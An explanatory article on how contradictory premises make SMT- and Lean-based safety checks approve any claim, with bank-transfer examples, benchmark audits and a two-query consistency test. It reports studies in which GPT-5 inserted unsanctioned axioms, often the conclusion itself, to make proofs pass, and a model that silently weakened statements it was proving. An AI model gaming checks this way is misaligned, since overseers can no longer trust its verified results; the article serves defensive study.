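# Inconsistent premises and false validity in automated reasoning safety checks

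## Why inconsistent premises make a reasoning check report success

An automated reasoning check is a program that uses formal logic to decide whether a statement follows from a set of rules and facts. Developers use these checks to safeguard AI systems. A typical check takes a written policy, the details of a case, and a claim an AI system has made about that case. Software, often a language model, translates all three into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether formulas can be true together, then works out whether the claim follows from the policy and the case details. If it does, the check reports success, and the claim goes to a customer or the AI system carries out the action it proposed.

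The method is appealing because its last step is a calculation that anybody can repeat. Its weakness is that in classical logic, every claim follows from rules and facts that contradict one another. When the premises are inconsistent, a check that tests only whether a claim follows will report success for any claim, true or false, even one about something that appears nowhere in the rules.

### Premises, conclusion and entailment

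In logic, an argument consists of premises and one conclusion. For a safety check, the premises are everything the check takes as given: the rules, such as "transfers over 1,000 need approval", and the facts of the case, such as "the amount is 1,500". The conclusion is the claim the check tests.

A set of formulas is *satisfiable* if some choice of values for the symbols they leave open, such as the amount of the transfer, makes every formula true. Otherwise it is *unsatisfiable*. Logicians call such a choice of values an interpretation, but "situation" is a plainer word for it. Premises are *inconsistent* when no situation makes them all true. Some textbooks instead call premises inconsistent when both a statement and its negation can be derived from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) explains that the two definitions are equivalent in classical first-order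 logic.

Premises *entail* a conclusion when there is no counterexample, meaning a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The notation Γ ⊨ C means that the premises Γ entail the conclusion C. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which uses theorem provers to look for flaws in the reasoning of language models, adopts entailment as its standard of correctness. The definition does not require the premises to be true, or even that they could all be true together, which is why inconsistent premises cause a problem.

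### Testing entailment by refutation

Solvers search for situations that satisfy formulas. To find out whether something follows, an engineer therefore has to turn the question around, and the equivalence that permits this is short:

Γ ⊨ C exactly when Γ together with ¬C is unsatisfiable.

The check gives the solver the premises and the negated conclusion. If the solver finds a situation that satisfies all of these formulas, that situation is a counterexample, and the conclusion does not follow from the premises. If no such situation exists, the conclusion follows, so the check reports an "unsatisfiable" result as "valid". This method is called proof by refutation.

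Most of the checks in question use an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which can handle numbers, arrays and similar data as well as plain truth values. Z3 is a widely used example, and *Propositional Logic*, a page from its guide, gives the same method for testing whether a formula is valid, which is to use Z3 to check whether the formula's negation is satisfiable. Z3 and its competitors accept a common input language, SMT-LIB. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines three possible answers. "Sat" means the solver found a satisfying situation, "unsat" means it established that none exists, and "unknown" means the search was inconclusive, for instance because time ran out. Satisfiability in full first-order logic is undecidable, so no solver can settle every case, and a careful check treats "unknown" as a failure to prove anything.

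*ATA* (2025) describes an AI agent that uses this method to decide claims against formalized terms and conditions. To prove that the terms cover a customer named Alice, the procedure adds the statement that she is not covered. If the solver returns "unsat", Alice is covered. If it returns "sat", she is not, and the situation the solver found is the counterexample. If the terms contradicted each other and this had not been checked first, a decision rule of this form would grant cover to everyone.

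### A transfer that passes both ways

A bank's check on money transfers makes the failure concrete. The rule is "transfers over 1,000 need approval". The facts are "the amount is 1,500" and "no approval is needed", the second of which is presumably an error, perhaps a wrongly filled field. The claim is "the transfer is allowed". In SMT-LIB, the whole problem takes nine lines:

```
(set-logic QF_LIA)
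(declare-const amount Int)
(declare-const needs_approval Bool)
(declare-const allowed Bool)
(assert (=> (> amount 1000) needs_approval))  ; the rule
(assert (= amount 1500))                      ; a fact
(assert (not needs_approval))                 ; a fact
(check-sat-assuming ((not allowed)))  ; does "allowed" follow?      unsat
(check-sat-assuming (allowed))        ; does "not allowed" follow?  unsat
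```

The first line sets up the solver for arithmetic on whole numbers. The next three declare the symbols, and each `assert` adds a premise. The arrow `=>` means "if … then". The command `check-sat-assuming` checks whether the premises are satisfiable together with one further formula, then discards that formula.

The first query tests the claim by adding its negation, "the transfer is not allowed". The solver returns "unsat", so the check reports that the claim is valid. The second query tests the opposite claim by adding "the transfer is allowed". The solver returns "unsat" again, so the check reports that the opposite claim is valid too.

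The symbol `allowed` occurs in none of the three premises, so the correct verdict is that they don't determine when the bank allows a transfer. If the engineer deletes the fact "no approval is needed", the solver returns "sat" for both queries and neither claim passes. With that fact in place, even the claim "the amount is 7" passes, although one premise gives the amount as 1,500.

Designers of such checks can overlook this outcome. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pair of queries and uses the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or not true) to argue that they cannot both return "unsat". This argument holds only if the premises are consistent. If some situation satisfies the premises, the claim is either true or false in that situation, so at least one query must return "sat". If no situation satisfies them, both queries return "unsat". *Sequent-Prover*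 (2026), which trains language models to reason with a solver, reports a puzzle with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people for which Z3 returned "unsat" for the hypothesis, for its negation, and for the premises alone.

### Why every conclusion follows

Under the semantic definition of entailment, premises entail a conclusion if there is no counterexample, meaning a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Inconsistent premises are not true in any situation, so there are no counterexamples and the premises entail every conclusion. The solver tests whether the premises and the negated claim are unsatisfiable together. Inconsistent premises are already unsatisfiable, so adding the negated claim leaves them unsatisfiable, regardless of its content.

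Ordinary steps of inference also show that inconsistent premises entail every statement, so the result is not just a technicality about empty collections. Suppose the premises yield both *p* and ¬*p* for some statement *p*, and let *q* be any statement.

1. *p*. In the bank's case, the transfer needs approval, which follows from the rule and the amount.
2. ¬*p*. The transfer does not need approval, which is one of the stated facts.
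3. *p* or *q*. This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true as soon as one side of it is.
4. *q*. This follows from lines 2 and 3: one of the two sides holds, and it is not *p*.

The same four-line derivation proves "the transfer is allowed" or "the transfer is not allowed", depending on which is substituted for *q*. Logicians call this result the principle of explosion, or *ex falso quodlibet*. The argument is usually named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis, but William of Soissons had already found it in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996).

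A different derivation is closer to what a refutation test does. It starts by assuming ¬*q*. The premises still yield *p* and ¬*p*, and classical logic permits a reasoner to reject an assumption that leads to a contradiction, which gives ¬¬*q* and hence *q*. The rule does not require the assumption to play any part in producing the contradiction, and here ¬*q* played none. An "unsat" answer from a refutation test likewise shows that the premises and the negated claim cannot all be true together, but not whether the negated claim contributed to the contradiction.

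Some logicians object to explosion because *q* may have nothing to do with the premises. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of human nature implies both that a hot dog is a sandwich and that it is not. Explosion would then let us deduce that the economy is sound. Some logics block one of the steps above, but SMT-LIB builds on classical logic, so explosion applies to any check that uses a standard solver.

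For any set of premises, three conditions are equivalent: the premises are satisfiable, they never entail both a statement and its negation, and there is at least one statement they do not entail. If even one claim fails the entailment check, the premises are therefore consistent. Inconsistent premises entail every statement, a property called explosion, so every claim passes the check.

### Why more premises do not help

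A contradiction does as much damage in a large body of good rules as in a small one, and correct information added later does not undo it. This is because classical entailment is *monotonic*: if Γ entails C, then Γ with any further premises added still entails C. Each new premise can only exclude situations, so it can only remove possible counterexamples. No situation satisfies inconsistent premises to begin with, so adding more premises cannot produce a counterexample.

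Suppose a clerk notices the problem with the transfer and adds a correct entry, "this transfer needs approval". The solver still returns "unsat" for both queries because the false entry is still among the premises. Adding more premises, even the approval itself, would not change either result. Only removing or amending a premise can restore consistency. If a check keeps one growing set of premises throughout a long conversation, a single contradiction makes every later claim pass, including claims about other subjects.

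Unlike classical logic, everyday reasoning lets people withdraw a conclusion when they learn of an exception. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) also uses, people told that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, then withdraw the inference when told that Tweety is a penguin. People write policies the same way. They state a general rule, add an exception some pages later, and expect the reader to let the exception override the rule. A direct translation into classical logic instead adds the exception as one more premise alongside the rule, and the two contradict each other whenever both apply.

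### Three places where the fault can sit

In the simplest case, the rules are inconsistent by themselves. A bank raises its daily limit from 5,000 to 10,000, and someone adds the new figure to the policy without deleting the old one. The formulas now set the limit equal to both 5,000 and 10,000. They contradict each other whatever the facts about a customer, so every claim in every case passes the check.

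Rules can also be consistent and yet contradict each other for certain inputs. Suppose the policy contains the rule "transfers over 1,000 need approval" and the exception "transfers between a customer's own accounts never need approval". A solver given only these two rules returns "sat", since a transfer of 400 satisfies both. The check works properly for small transfers and for large transfers to other people. But when a customer moves 1,500 from a current account to a savings account, both rules apply, and every claim passes for that customer. The facts alone may also introduce the conflict, as in the worked example, where a single entry contradicts the rule. Contradictions in stored data are fairly common and can come from data entry mistakes or from combining several sources. This kind of fault is the most awkward for a tester, because neither a test of the rules alone nor a test on typical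 cases will find it.

A rule can also be faulty without making the premises inconsistent. A typing error in one of the figures might produce the rule "if the amount is over 1,000 and under 500, block the transfer". Classical logic counts an "if … then" statement as false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. No amount is both over 1,000 and under 500, so the rule is true in every situation and excludes none. The premises remain satisfiable, and the rule doesn't cause a claim such as "the transfer is allowed" to pass, but it gives no protection. If the property under test has the same impossible "if" part, it passes whatever its "then" part says, so the solver will confirm both that all such transfers are blocked and that none are. A *vacuous pass* is one to which the conclusion, or part of the property, contributed nothing. Explosion produces vacuous passes for every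 claim, while an impossible "if" part produces them only for statements that depend on it.

The two faults are closely related. Together, the rule about large transfers and the exception for own accounts entail that no transfer over 1,000 between a customer's own accounts exists. As long as no such transfer comes up, any rule about one holds vacuously, because nothing can meet its "if" part. When the facts of a case include such a transfer, the premises become inconsistent. In general, adding a fact A to consistent rules produces an inconsistency exactly when the rules entail ¬A, in which case they already entailed "if A, then *q*" for every *q*.

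### Following from the rules and being compatible with them

Whether inconsistent premises make a check too lenient depends on what the check tests. The checks described so far test whether the claim *follows* from the premises. A check can instead test whether the claim is *compatible* with the premises, by giving the solver the premises and the unnegated claim. The last two columns of the table show the results for the claim "the transfer is allowed", first without the faulty fact and then with it.

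| Question | Formulas given to the solver | Answer that counts as a pass | Consistent premises that do not settle the claim | Inconsistent premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claim follow? | premises and negated claim | unsat | fails | passes |
| Is the claim compatible? | premises and claim | sat | passes | fails |

In 1988 Reiter described two definitions that database researchers then used for what it means for a database to satisfy a constraint: the database and the constraint are satisfiable together, or the database entails the constraint. Reiter rejected both. Suppose a constraint requires every employee to have a social security number. A database that lists Mary as an employee but contains no number for her should fail, yet it passes under the first definition because she may have a number that nobody entered. An empty database should pass, yet it fails under the second definition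 because it does not entail the constraint. Reiter proposed reading constraints as statements about what the database "knows" rather than about the world.

Reiter's objection to compatibility carries over to safety checks. A claim that is merely compatible with the rules may have no support in them, which is a good reason to demand entailment. The drawback is that an entailment check approves everything when the premises are inconsistent, as the last column of the table shows, and it may run for a long time before an approved claim turns out to be wrong. A compatibility check with the same premises refuses everything, and users will complain within the day.

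The designer of a check has to look at which solver answer leads to permission, because two entailment tests can behave in opposite ways when their premises are inconsistent. If "unsat" leads to permission, contradictory premises permit everything. But a check that blocks a transfer whenever the premises entail that the transfer is forbidden, and lets it through otherwise, will block every transfer.

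### False premises and faulty checkers

Premises can be false without being inconsistent. If the clerk types 150 in place of 1,500, the premises "transfers over 1,000 need approval" and "the amount is 150" are satisfiable, so no explosion occurs. The check may well approve something it should not, but it still passes only the claims that follow from the premises, and its report that they follow is correct. *VeriCoT* (2025), a method for validating a language model's chain of reasoning, gives the example of the premise "the sky is purple". A logical check can list this among the premises on which the reasoning depends, but it does not establish that anyone should accept it. That requires comparing the premise with the source text or with the world, and *VeriCoT* uses a second language model to do this.

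At least one of a set of inconsistent premises is false or mistranslates its source, because they cannot all be true. A solver can often detect the inconsistency from the formulas alone, but it cannot determine from them that the amount should have been 1,500.

In every example above, the solver correctly finds that the premises and the negated claim are unsatisfiable. The mistake lies in the premises and in what the check infers from that answer. A bug in the checker is a separate problem, because it can make the checker accept a false result even when nothing is wrong with the premises. In 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported such a bug, since fixed, in Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. Replacing the solver or running a second one beside it is a sensible precaution against bugs, but given the bank's contradictory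 premises, two correct solvers will both report that the transfer is allowed.

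## How inconsistent premises arise when a language model writes them

One bad entry made the bank's premises inconsistent, and anyone who read all three lines would probably have noticed it. Real policies run to many pages, and a language model often translates them into formulas, a process researchers call *autoformalization*. The model can create a contradiction by mistranslating a sentence or adding a premise that nobody gave it. It can also reproduce a contradiction by correctly translating a policy or a customer's message that contradicts itself.

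### Translation errors

The simplest error is a flipped negation, where the model writes P for ¬P or the reverse. Sentences with two negatives make this more likely. Suppose a bank's policy includes "no customer may send money abroad unless verified". With V for "the customer is verified" and A for "the customer may send money abroad", the correct formula is ¬V → ¬A. A model that loses the first negation writes V → ¬A, which bars verified customers instead of unverified ones. Suppose also that premium customers (P) are all verified and may all send money abroad, so the premises include P → V and P → A. For a premium customer, the premises then yield both A and ¬A. For everybody else they remain satisfiable, so the error stays hidden until the system checks a premium customer's case.

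Premises can also conflict when every formula is a fair translation of its own sentence. Take "fees are not refundable" on page 2 of a policy and "we refund fees charged in error" on page 9. A model that works sentence by sentence, or that receives the document in pieces, produces these two formulas:

```
fee → ¬refundable
(fee ∧ error) → refundable
```

Like the bank's exception for transfers between a customer's own accounts, the second formula contradicts the first whenever both apply. The first should have been (fee ∧ ¬error) → ¬refundable, but nobody could write that from page 2 alone. Airline refund rules, which list exempt tickets, have the same structure.

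A language model sometimes gives two concepts the same name. Banks distinguish the ledger balance, which counts every completed transaction, from the available balance, which leaves out money on hold, but they may call either one "the balance" in letters to customers. If the model declares a single symbol for both, the records produce balance = 1200 and balance = 900, which cannot both be true. The opposite mistake, giving one concept two names, tends to make a check too strict, because the rule is no longer connected to the facts it should apply to.

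*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives a mathematical example of merged concepts. The original problem concerns n increasing numbers, a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ, and defines aₙ₊₁ as a₁, so that the list closes into a circle. The formal version uses a single sequence, a₀ to aₙ, for both the increasing list and the circle. Its hypotheses are a₀ < a₁ < … < aₙ and aₙ = a₀, which contradict each other for every n of at least 1.

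Units cause a similar clash, because the numbers in a solver have no units. A customer's message might give a transfer as 1,500 pounds while the payment system records it as 150,000 pence. If the model copies both figures, the premises contain amount = 1500 and amount = 150000, which contradict each other. If the model copies only the figure in pence, the premises stay consistent. The check then wrongly compares 150,000 with a limit in pounds, but it doesn't approve everything, as it would with contradictory premises.

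As the units example shows, whether a mistranslation produces a contradiction depends on the other premises. A flipped negation makes a rule wrong, and if that rule overlaps with another, it also makes the premises inconsistent. The inconsistency is worse for a check that never tests its premises for consistency, but arguably helpful for one that does, because it exposes a mistake that would otherwise stay hidden.

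### Invented premises

A model may also add a premise that the source doesn't contain, often because the proof fails without it. In the bank's case, a model might add the plausible assumption that small transfers need no approval, written as amount < 2000 → ¬needs_approval. For the transfer of 1,500, this contradicts the bank's rule.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a related case in which a language model wrote proofs about a compiler in Rocq, a proof-checking program like Lean. The model had marked some steps as admitted, which means Rocq accepts them without proof. The last two of these steps rested on the false assumption that certain variables were always different (in effect, x ≠ y), when in some programs they are the same. The model repaired the proof. The most serious concern in the paper is that the model silently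 changed the statements it had to prove to make them easier.

The most detailed figures on invented premises come from *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), which examines whether a model that controls both the translation and the proof would distort the translation to get a proof. Kim et al. call this *formalization gaming* and define it as a case where an unfaithful translation lets a proof succeed when a faithful one would not have, regardless of intent.

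They tested GPT-5, in its August 2025 version, and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English. Of these, 203 came from FOLIO, a dataset of short stories with conclusions to classify as true, false or uncertain. The other 100 came from Multi-LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The models translated the premises into axioms for the proof assistant Lean and the conclusion into a theorem, then tried to prove the theorem or its negation. Kim and colleagues ran each condition three times and compared two ways of organizing the work:

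- In one-pass generation, the model writes the axioms, the theorem and the proof together.
- In two-stage generation, one call writes the axioms and the theorem. Another call receives them along with the original English, and an instruction to supply the proof without changing them.

In both, a model whose Lean code failed to compile saw the error messages and had up to three attempts.

Two-stage generation records the original axioms, so a simple program could find any added in the proof stage. Despite the instruction, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs and DeepSeek-R1 in one. Kim and colleagues excluded two of GPT-5's cases because the problems were faulty. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, classify the remaining 105, which came from 88 problems.

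| What GPT-5 added at the proof stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself, as an axiom | 59 |
| Common knowledge that the premises do not contain | 17 |
| A statement with no basis in the premises or in common knowledge | 13 |
| An axiom that made the premises contradictory | 12 |
| A mistranslation | 2 |
| An addition that the judging model considered faithful | 2 |

Only the 12 contradictions lead to explosion, but an axiom that states the conclusion C makes a proof of C just as worthless, because any premises that include C entail it. Adding C leaves the premises satisfiable unless the original ones already entail ¬C, so a test for contradictions can miss the problem.

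One FOLIO problem had a premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and a conclusion that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise as a fact about a place and the conclusion as a fact about an event. The proof needed a rule connecting the two, but GPT-5 added the conclusion itself as an axiom. Lean accepted the proof, although GPT-5 gave "uncertain" as its final answer.

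GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a last resort. For 73 of the 88 problems, it added an axiom in some runs and not in others, and the runs with an addition took more attempts at the proof stage, 2.06 on average against 1.31. The experiment's design may have encouraged this, because the proof stage could not send a bad translation back. When the axioms were too weak, it could only report failure or change the axioms. Many production systems have a similar loop, in which the model receives an error message and tries again until the checker accepts the result.

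Answers also became less reliable. On FOLIO, GPT-5 gave 111 wrong definite answers in the two-stage runs, compared with 21 in the ordinary one-pass runs. In 90 of the 111, the correct answer was "uncertain". A safety check that made this error would rule definitely on something the premises leave open. Invented axioms can't explain all of these errors, because the comparison found only 73 runs with invented axioms on FOLIO. Unstable translation probably explains some of the others. One run translated the sentence "someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person, and another translated it as a claim about everyone. If a team tests one translation of its policy and then generates a new one for live use, it hasn't tested the premises that the live check relies on.

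DeepSeek-R1's errors were mostly in the translation stage, where it wrote premises that were wrong but consistent.

### Proving the same conclusion true and false

One-pass generation leaves no earlier version of the axioms to compare with, so Kim and colleagues instead gave the model each problem twice. They instructed it once to prove the conclusion true and once to prove it false, and to report failure if it could not. In a variant meant to make the model less likely to report failure, the prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough and left out the worked example of reporting failure.

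This resembles the pair of solver queries in the bank's example, except that those queries shared the same premises, while here the model writes new axioms each time. So if both proofs succeed, either the translations differ, or the English premises contradict each other and faithful translations preserve the contradiction.

Depending on the model and the prompt, both proofs succeeded at least once for 7 to 11 of the 203 FOLIO problems. Most of these turned out to be faults in FOLIO. Seven problems, based on two stories, had contradictory premises:

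- In a story about a student called Hannah, everyone who works in student jobs needs to earn money: W → E. A later premise is that Hannah works in student jobs and that, if she needs to earn money, she does not need to earn money: W ∧ (E → ¬E). W yields E, and E yields ¬E.
- In a story about James, one premise is that he works in the lab: L. The next is that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job: ¬L ∧ ¬P.

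An eighth problem had the wrong label. After Kim and colleagues removed all eight, only four FOLIO problems had proofs in both directions, all from GPT-5 under the tempting prompt. They had used a revised edition of FOLIO, so these contradictions had survived at least one round of correction. There may be more, since the method reveals a contradictory story only when a model proves both answers.

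On Multi-LogiEval, the double successes had more varied causes, including unfaithful translations. One question was "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" This is true if it is read as "if Alex got sunburnt, the weather was sunny", because the weather was sunny anyway, but false if it is read as "Alex got sunburnt and the weather was sunny", because the premises imply that Alex did not get sunburnt. Both proofs are valid and involve no contradiction.

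Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in one-pass generation. When told which answer to prove, the models reported failure in 40% to 76% of runs. Much of this was right, because at most one answer can be correct for a problem with consistent premises. The judging model also examined 124 wrong definite answers from one-pass generation and considered the translation faithful in 95. A valid proof from faithful, consistent premises cannot give a wrong answer, so some of the 95 presumably reflect bad labels, ambiguous questions or mistakes by the judge. Among the wrong answers, unfaithful translations did seem more common when the models were told which answer to prove. The judge found them in 17 of 49 errors with this hint and in 12 of 75 without it.

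This is moderately good news for anyone who lets a single model write everything, but it covers only two models from 2025 on short puzzles. The judge also missed an error in six of the 50 verdicts that Kim and colleagues checked by hand. Both models were always allowed to report failure, an option they would not have in a system that keeps asking until it gets a proof.

### Contradictions from users

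The contradiction can also come from the user. Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot that they have never had an account there, then says three messages later that the bank closed their account in March. Let H mean "the customer has had an account" and C mean "the bank closed the customer's account". The messages translate correctly as ¬H and C. The bank's definitions supply C → H, since a bank can close only an account that existed, so the three premises are inconsistent.

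If the check treats users' statements as facts, the chatbot could now promise the customer a refund of any size, and the check would approve it. The customer may have been careless or thinking of another bank, but the formulas would be the same if they had contradicted themselves on purpose.

### Whether anything notices

Most of these routes would matter less if language models reliably noticed contradictory premises. Gandolfi's *How LLMs could Fool a Proof Checker* tested this on GPT-o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, together with the proof assistants Isabelle and Coq. Gandolfi presented the work at an April 2025 workshop of EuroProofNet (2025), a European research network on formal proof.

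The test used assumptions about probabilities, where contradictions are easy to overlook. For example, suppose P(A) = 0.7, P(B) = 0.6 and P(A and B) = 0.2. Each number is reasonable on its own, but the probability of "A or B" would be 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1, and no probability can exceed 1. Gandolfi prepared eight inconsistent examples involving between one and five events or variables, one of which GPT-o1 had written. For each, Gandolfi asked for a proof of one consequence and then a proof of a conflicting one. Gandolfi also used five consistent examples to test GPT-o1 for false alarms.

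When the request did not mention inconsistency, GPT-o1's results depended on how complex the example was. Of the seven examples it had not written itself, it flagged three at the first request and missed three. Whether it flagged the largest depended on the form of the request. When Gandolfi then asked for the conflicting proof in the same chat, GPT-o1 flagged all three examples it had missed, but in a separate chat it flagged only one of them. A safety check that handles one claim at a time is like the separate chat, because it doesn't process the two conflicting results together.

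Isabelle and Coq flagged none of the eight when only verifying finished proofs, but occasionally flagged some when they had to find proof steps.

GPT-o1's results changed considerably when the prompt raised the possibility of inconsistency. Gandolfi retested three examples this way. GPT-o1 recognized the inconsistency in all three, and Gandolfi judged its performance comparable to that of human experts. At this step Coq flagged four of the eight examples, two of them only for some forms of the request, and Isabelle flagged none. These samples are very small, and a different result on one example would lower GPT-o1's success rate with the prompt from 100% to 67%. Gandolfi also found that GPT-o1 could produce inconsistent assumptions on request, from which both proof assistants would certify opposite conclusions.

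Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Gandolfi's test on the several generations of models OpenAI has released since GPT-o1. The closest later evidence comes from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with extended reasoning, 92 mathematical problems paired with Lean translations and asked whether each translation contained a specified type of error. One type, "formalization errors", includes both contradictory premises and mistakes such as wrong connectives. The F1 score combines the share of real errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.15 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.18 for detecting formalization errors, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for detecting wrong definitions.

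Across all six types of error, the models found most of the real errors but raised far more false alarms than correct ones. The results were poor even though the prompt described the type of error to look for, as in the more favorable half of Gandolfi's test. The mathematics was much harder, though, and contradictions were only part of the category. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a model to notice contradictions on its own, but explicitly asking it to look for them takes little effort and probably helps.

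### Contradictory hypotheses in published benchmarks

The same study shows how often formal statements with such faults get into use. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks of how well AI systems prove theorems in Lean: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Including modified copies ("forks") and subsets, the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates. Both people and language models contributed translations to such benchmarks, so the results don't measure the error rate of models alone.

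Automated checkers produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings about Lean's arithmetic conventions. For example, Lean evaluates division by zero as zero, and does the same for 2 − 3 in the natural numbers, so a statement can mean something other than what its author intended. For 398 findings, the checkers also produced a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. The largest group was 199 axioms written into problem files, all in ProverBench. A system could cite these axioms instead of proving anything. Another 79 findings were theorems with a concrete counterexample.

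One of the checkers looks for vacuous theorems, whose hypotheses cannot all be true, such as a theorem about a number x with x < 0 and x > 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues do not give a separate count for this checker. Subtracting the other groups from 398 would not give that count, because a single statement can trigger several checkers and the published breakdown leaves out some smaller categories.

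They do analyze one vacuous theorem in detail, from an early version of CombiBench. The original problem, from the shortlist for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an endless repeating string W of the letters a and b. Its minimal period is N, meaning that N is the smallest number of places by which one can shift the string and get the same string back. The problem also specifies a positive whole number n, with N > 2ⁿ. The translation expressed minimality like this:

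```
for every N' < N:  ¬Periodic(W, N')
```

Periodic(W, c) means that W(z + c) = W(z) at every position z. The formula looks right, but it forgets zero:

1. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2, so N is at least 3, and 0 is among the values of N' that the formula covers.
2. For N' = 0, the formula gives ¬Periodic(W, 0).
3. Periodic(W, 0) means that W(z + 0) = W(z), which is true of every string.

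The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and an AI system could "solve" the Olympiad problem in a few lines without using any of its mathematics. The correct condition is 0 < N' < N, and the benchmark's maintainers have since fixed the statement. The error probably got in because the translator was thinking about repeating strings and didn't consider a shift of zero places. Business rules have similar edge cases, such as an order with no items or a customer with no account.

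Another audit from 2026 suggests that faulty translations in general are common. *Ground False* examined 367 ProofNet statements and found 104 mathematically false and another 100 that were not false but still failed to match their source. Any vacuous theorems in the sample would be among the 100, because a vacuous theorem is true. In six other benchmarks, the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60%, and *Ground False* attributes the difference mainly to how carefully people curated them. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu argue that the published success rates of AI provers mix up several things, including whether the problems were vacuous.

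### Why a proof assistant accepts such theorems

Lean is correct to accept the CombiBench theorem. A Lean theorem has the form "if these hypotheses hold, then this conclusion holds", and its proof is a function that takes proofs of the hypotheses and returns a proof of the conclusion. If one hypothesis is P and another is ¬P, the function can combine their proofs into a proof of False, Lean's name for a statement with no proof, and from that it can produce a proof of anything. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that each step follows the rules. The "if … then" statement is true, but only vacuously, because its hypotheses can't all hold.

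Lean could not reject every theorem with contradictory hypotheses, because satisfiability is undecidable. Mathematicians also need to reason from impossible assumptions, as they do in proofs by contradiction and in proofs by cases that rule out a case that cannot occur.

Lean users have a standard way to find out what a proof takes for granted. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. An honest mathematical proof should show at most Lean's three standard axioms. The command catches invented axioms and also `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, but it doesn't catch contradictory hypotheses. The following Lean code proves that a transfer is allowed from the same contradiction, stated in two ways:

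```
-- The premises are hypotheses of the theorem.
theorem t1 (NeedsApproval Allowed : Prop)
    (h1 : NeedsApproval) (h2 : ¬NeedsApproval) : Allowed :=
  absurd h1 h2
#print axioms t1   -- t1 does not depend on any axioms

-- The premises are axioms.
axiom NeedsApproval : Prop
axiom Allowed : Prop
axiom a1 : NeedsApproval
axiom a2 : ¬NeedsApproval
theorem t2 : Allowed := absurd a1 a2
#print axioms t2   -- lists Allowed, NeedsApproval, a1 and a2
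```

In `t1`, the premises `h1` and `h2` are part of the theorem's statement. The theorem states only that the conclusion follows if they are true, so it depends on no axioms and the command lists none. For `t2`, the file declares the premises as axioms, so the command lists them. A shorter example comes from a Lean forum thread, *What lean can't do*, in which Young (2022) asked whether Lean's design guarantees that a result is correct. Another user, Yakov Pechersky, replied with a proof that 3 = 4 from the hypothesis 1 = 2, for which Lean reported "no axioms".

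Listing the axioms is of limited use even when the premises are axioms, as in the study by Kim and colleagues. The list then includes every premise, whether it came from the source or the model made it up, so someone still has to compare the list with the original text. Lean cannot make that comparison, and according to the *Axioms* chapter of its reference manual, it also cannot check whether new axioms are consistent.

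The hypotheses may not be next to the theorem, because Lean lets an author declare variables and assumptions earlier in a file and carry them into later theorems. In the discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) warned that a misleading proof could be as simple as some inconsistent variables placed before the theorem, but added that this had been rare so far.

For this reason, the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* guidelines treat "which axioms does the proof use?" and "does it prove what you claim?" as separate questions. Stricter software still leaves the second question open. The Lean manual recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Comparator checks that the theorem exactly matches a trusted copy of the statement, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and, in its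 strictest mode, that several independently written kernels accept it. If the trusted copy itself has contradictory hypotheses, as the CombiBench problem did, a proof that exploits them will pass all these checks.

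## Testing the premises before the conclusion

Lean's strictest checks accept a proof from contradictory hypotheses because none of them tests whether the hypotheses can all be true at once. A safety check built on an SMT solver can run that test with the same solver, usually in one more query.

### Two queries and four outcomes

Let M stand for the standing rules, P for the facts of the case and C for the claim. With ∧ for "and", the premises are M ∧ P. The procedure has three steps:

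1. Each time the rules change, test M by itself before it goes live. Unless the solver returns "sat", keep the new rules out of use.
2. For each request, test M ∧ P ∧ ¬C. This is the usual refutation test.
3. Then test M ∧ P ∧ C.

| M ∧ P ∧ ¬C | M ∧ P ∧ C | Outcome | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsat | sat | The claim follows | Approve |
| sat | unsat | The premises refute the claim | Reject |
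| sat | sat | The claim is undetermined | Do not approve; look for a missing fact or rule |
| unsat | unsat | The premises are inconsistent | Do not approve; report the premises as faulty |

The last row needs no separate test of the premises. In any situation that satisfies them, the claim is either true or false, so both queries return "unsat" exactly when the premises are inconsistent.

The bank's transfer example can produce all four outcomes if the bank adds this rule to its policy: "a transfer is allowed exactly when it needs no approval or has approval". The claim is still "the transfer is allowed", and the amount is 1,500 in every row.

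| Further fact in the case | M ∧ P ∧ ¬C | M ∧ P ∧ C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transfer has approval | unsat | sat | follows |
| The transfer does not have approval | sat | unsat | refuted |
| None | sat | sat | undetermined |
| No approval is needed | unsat | unsat | inconsistent |

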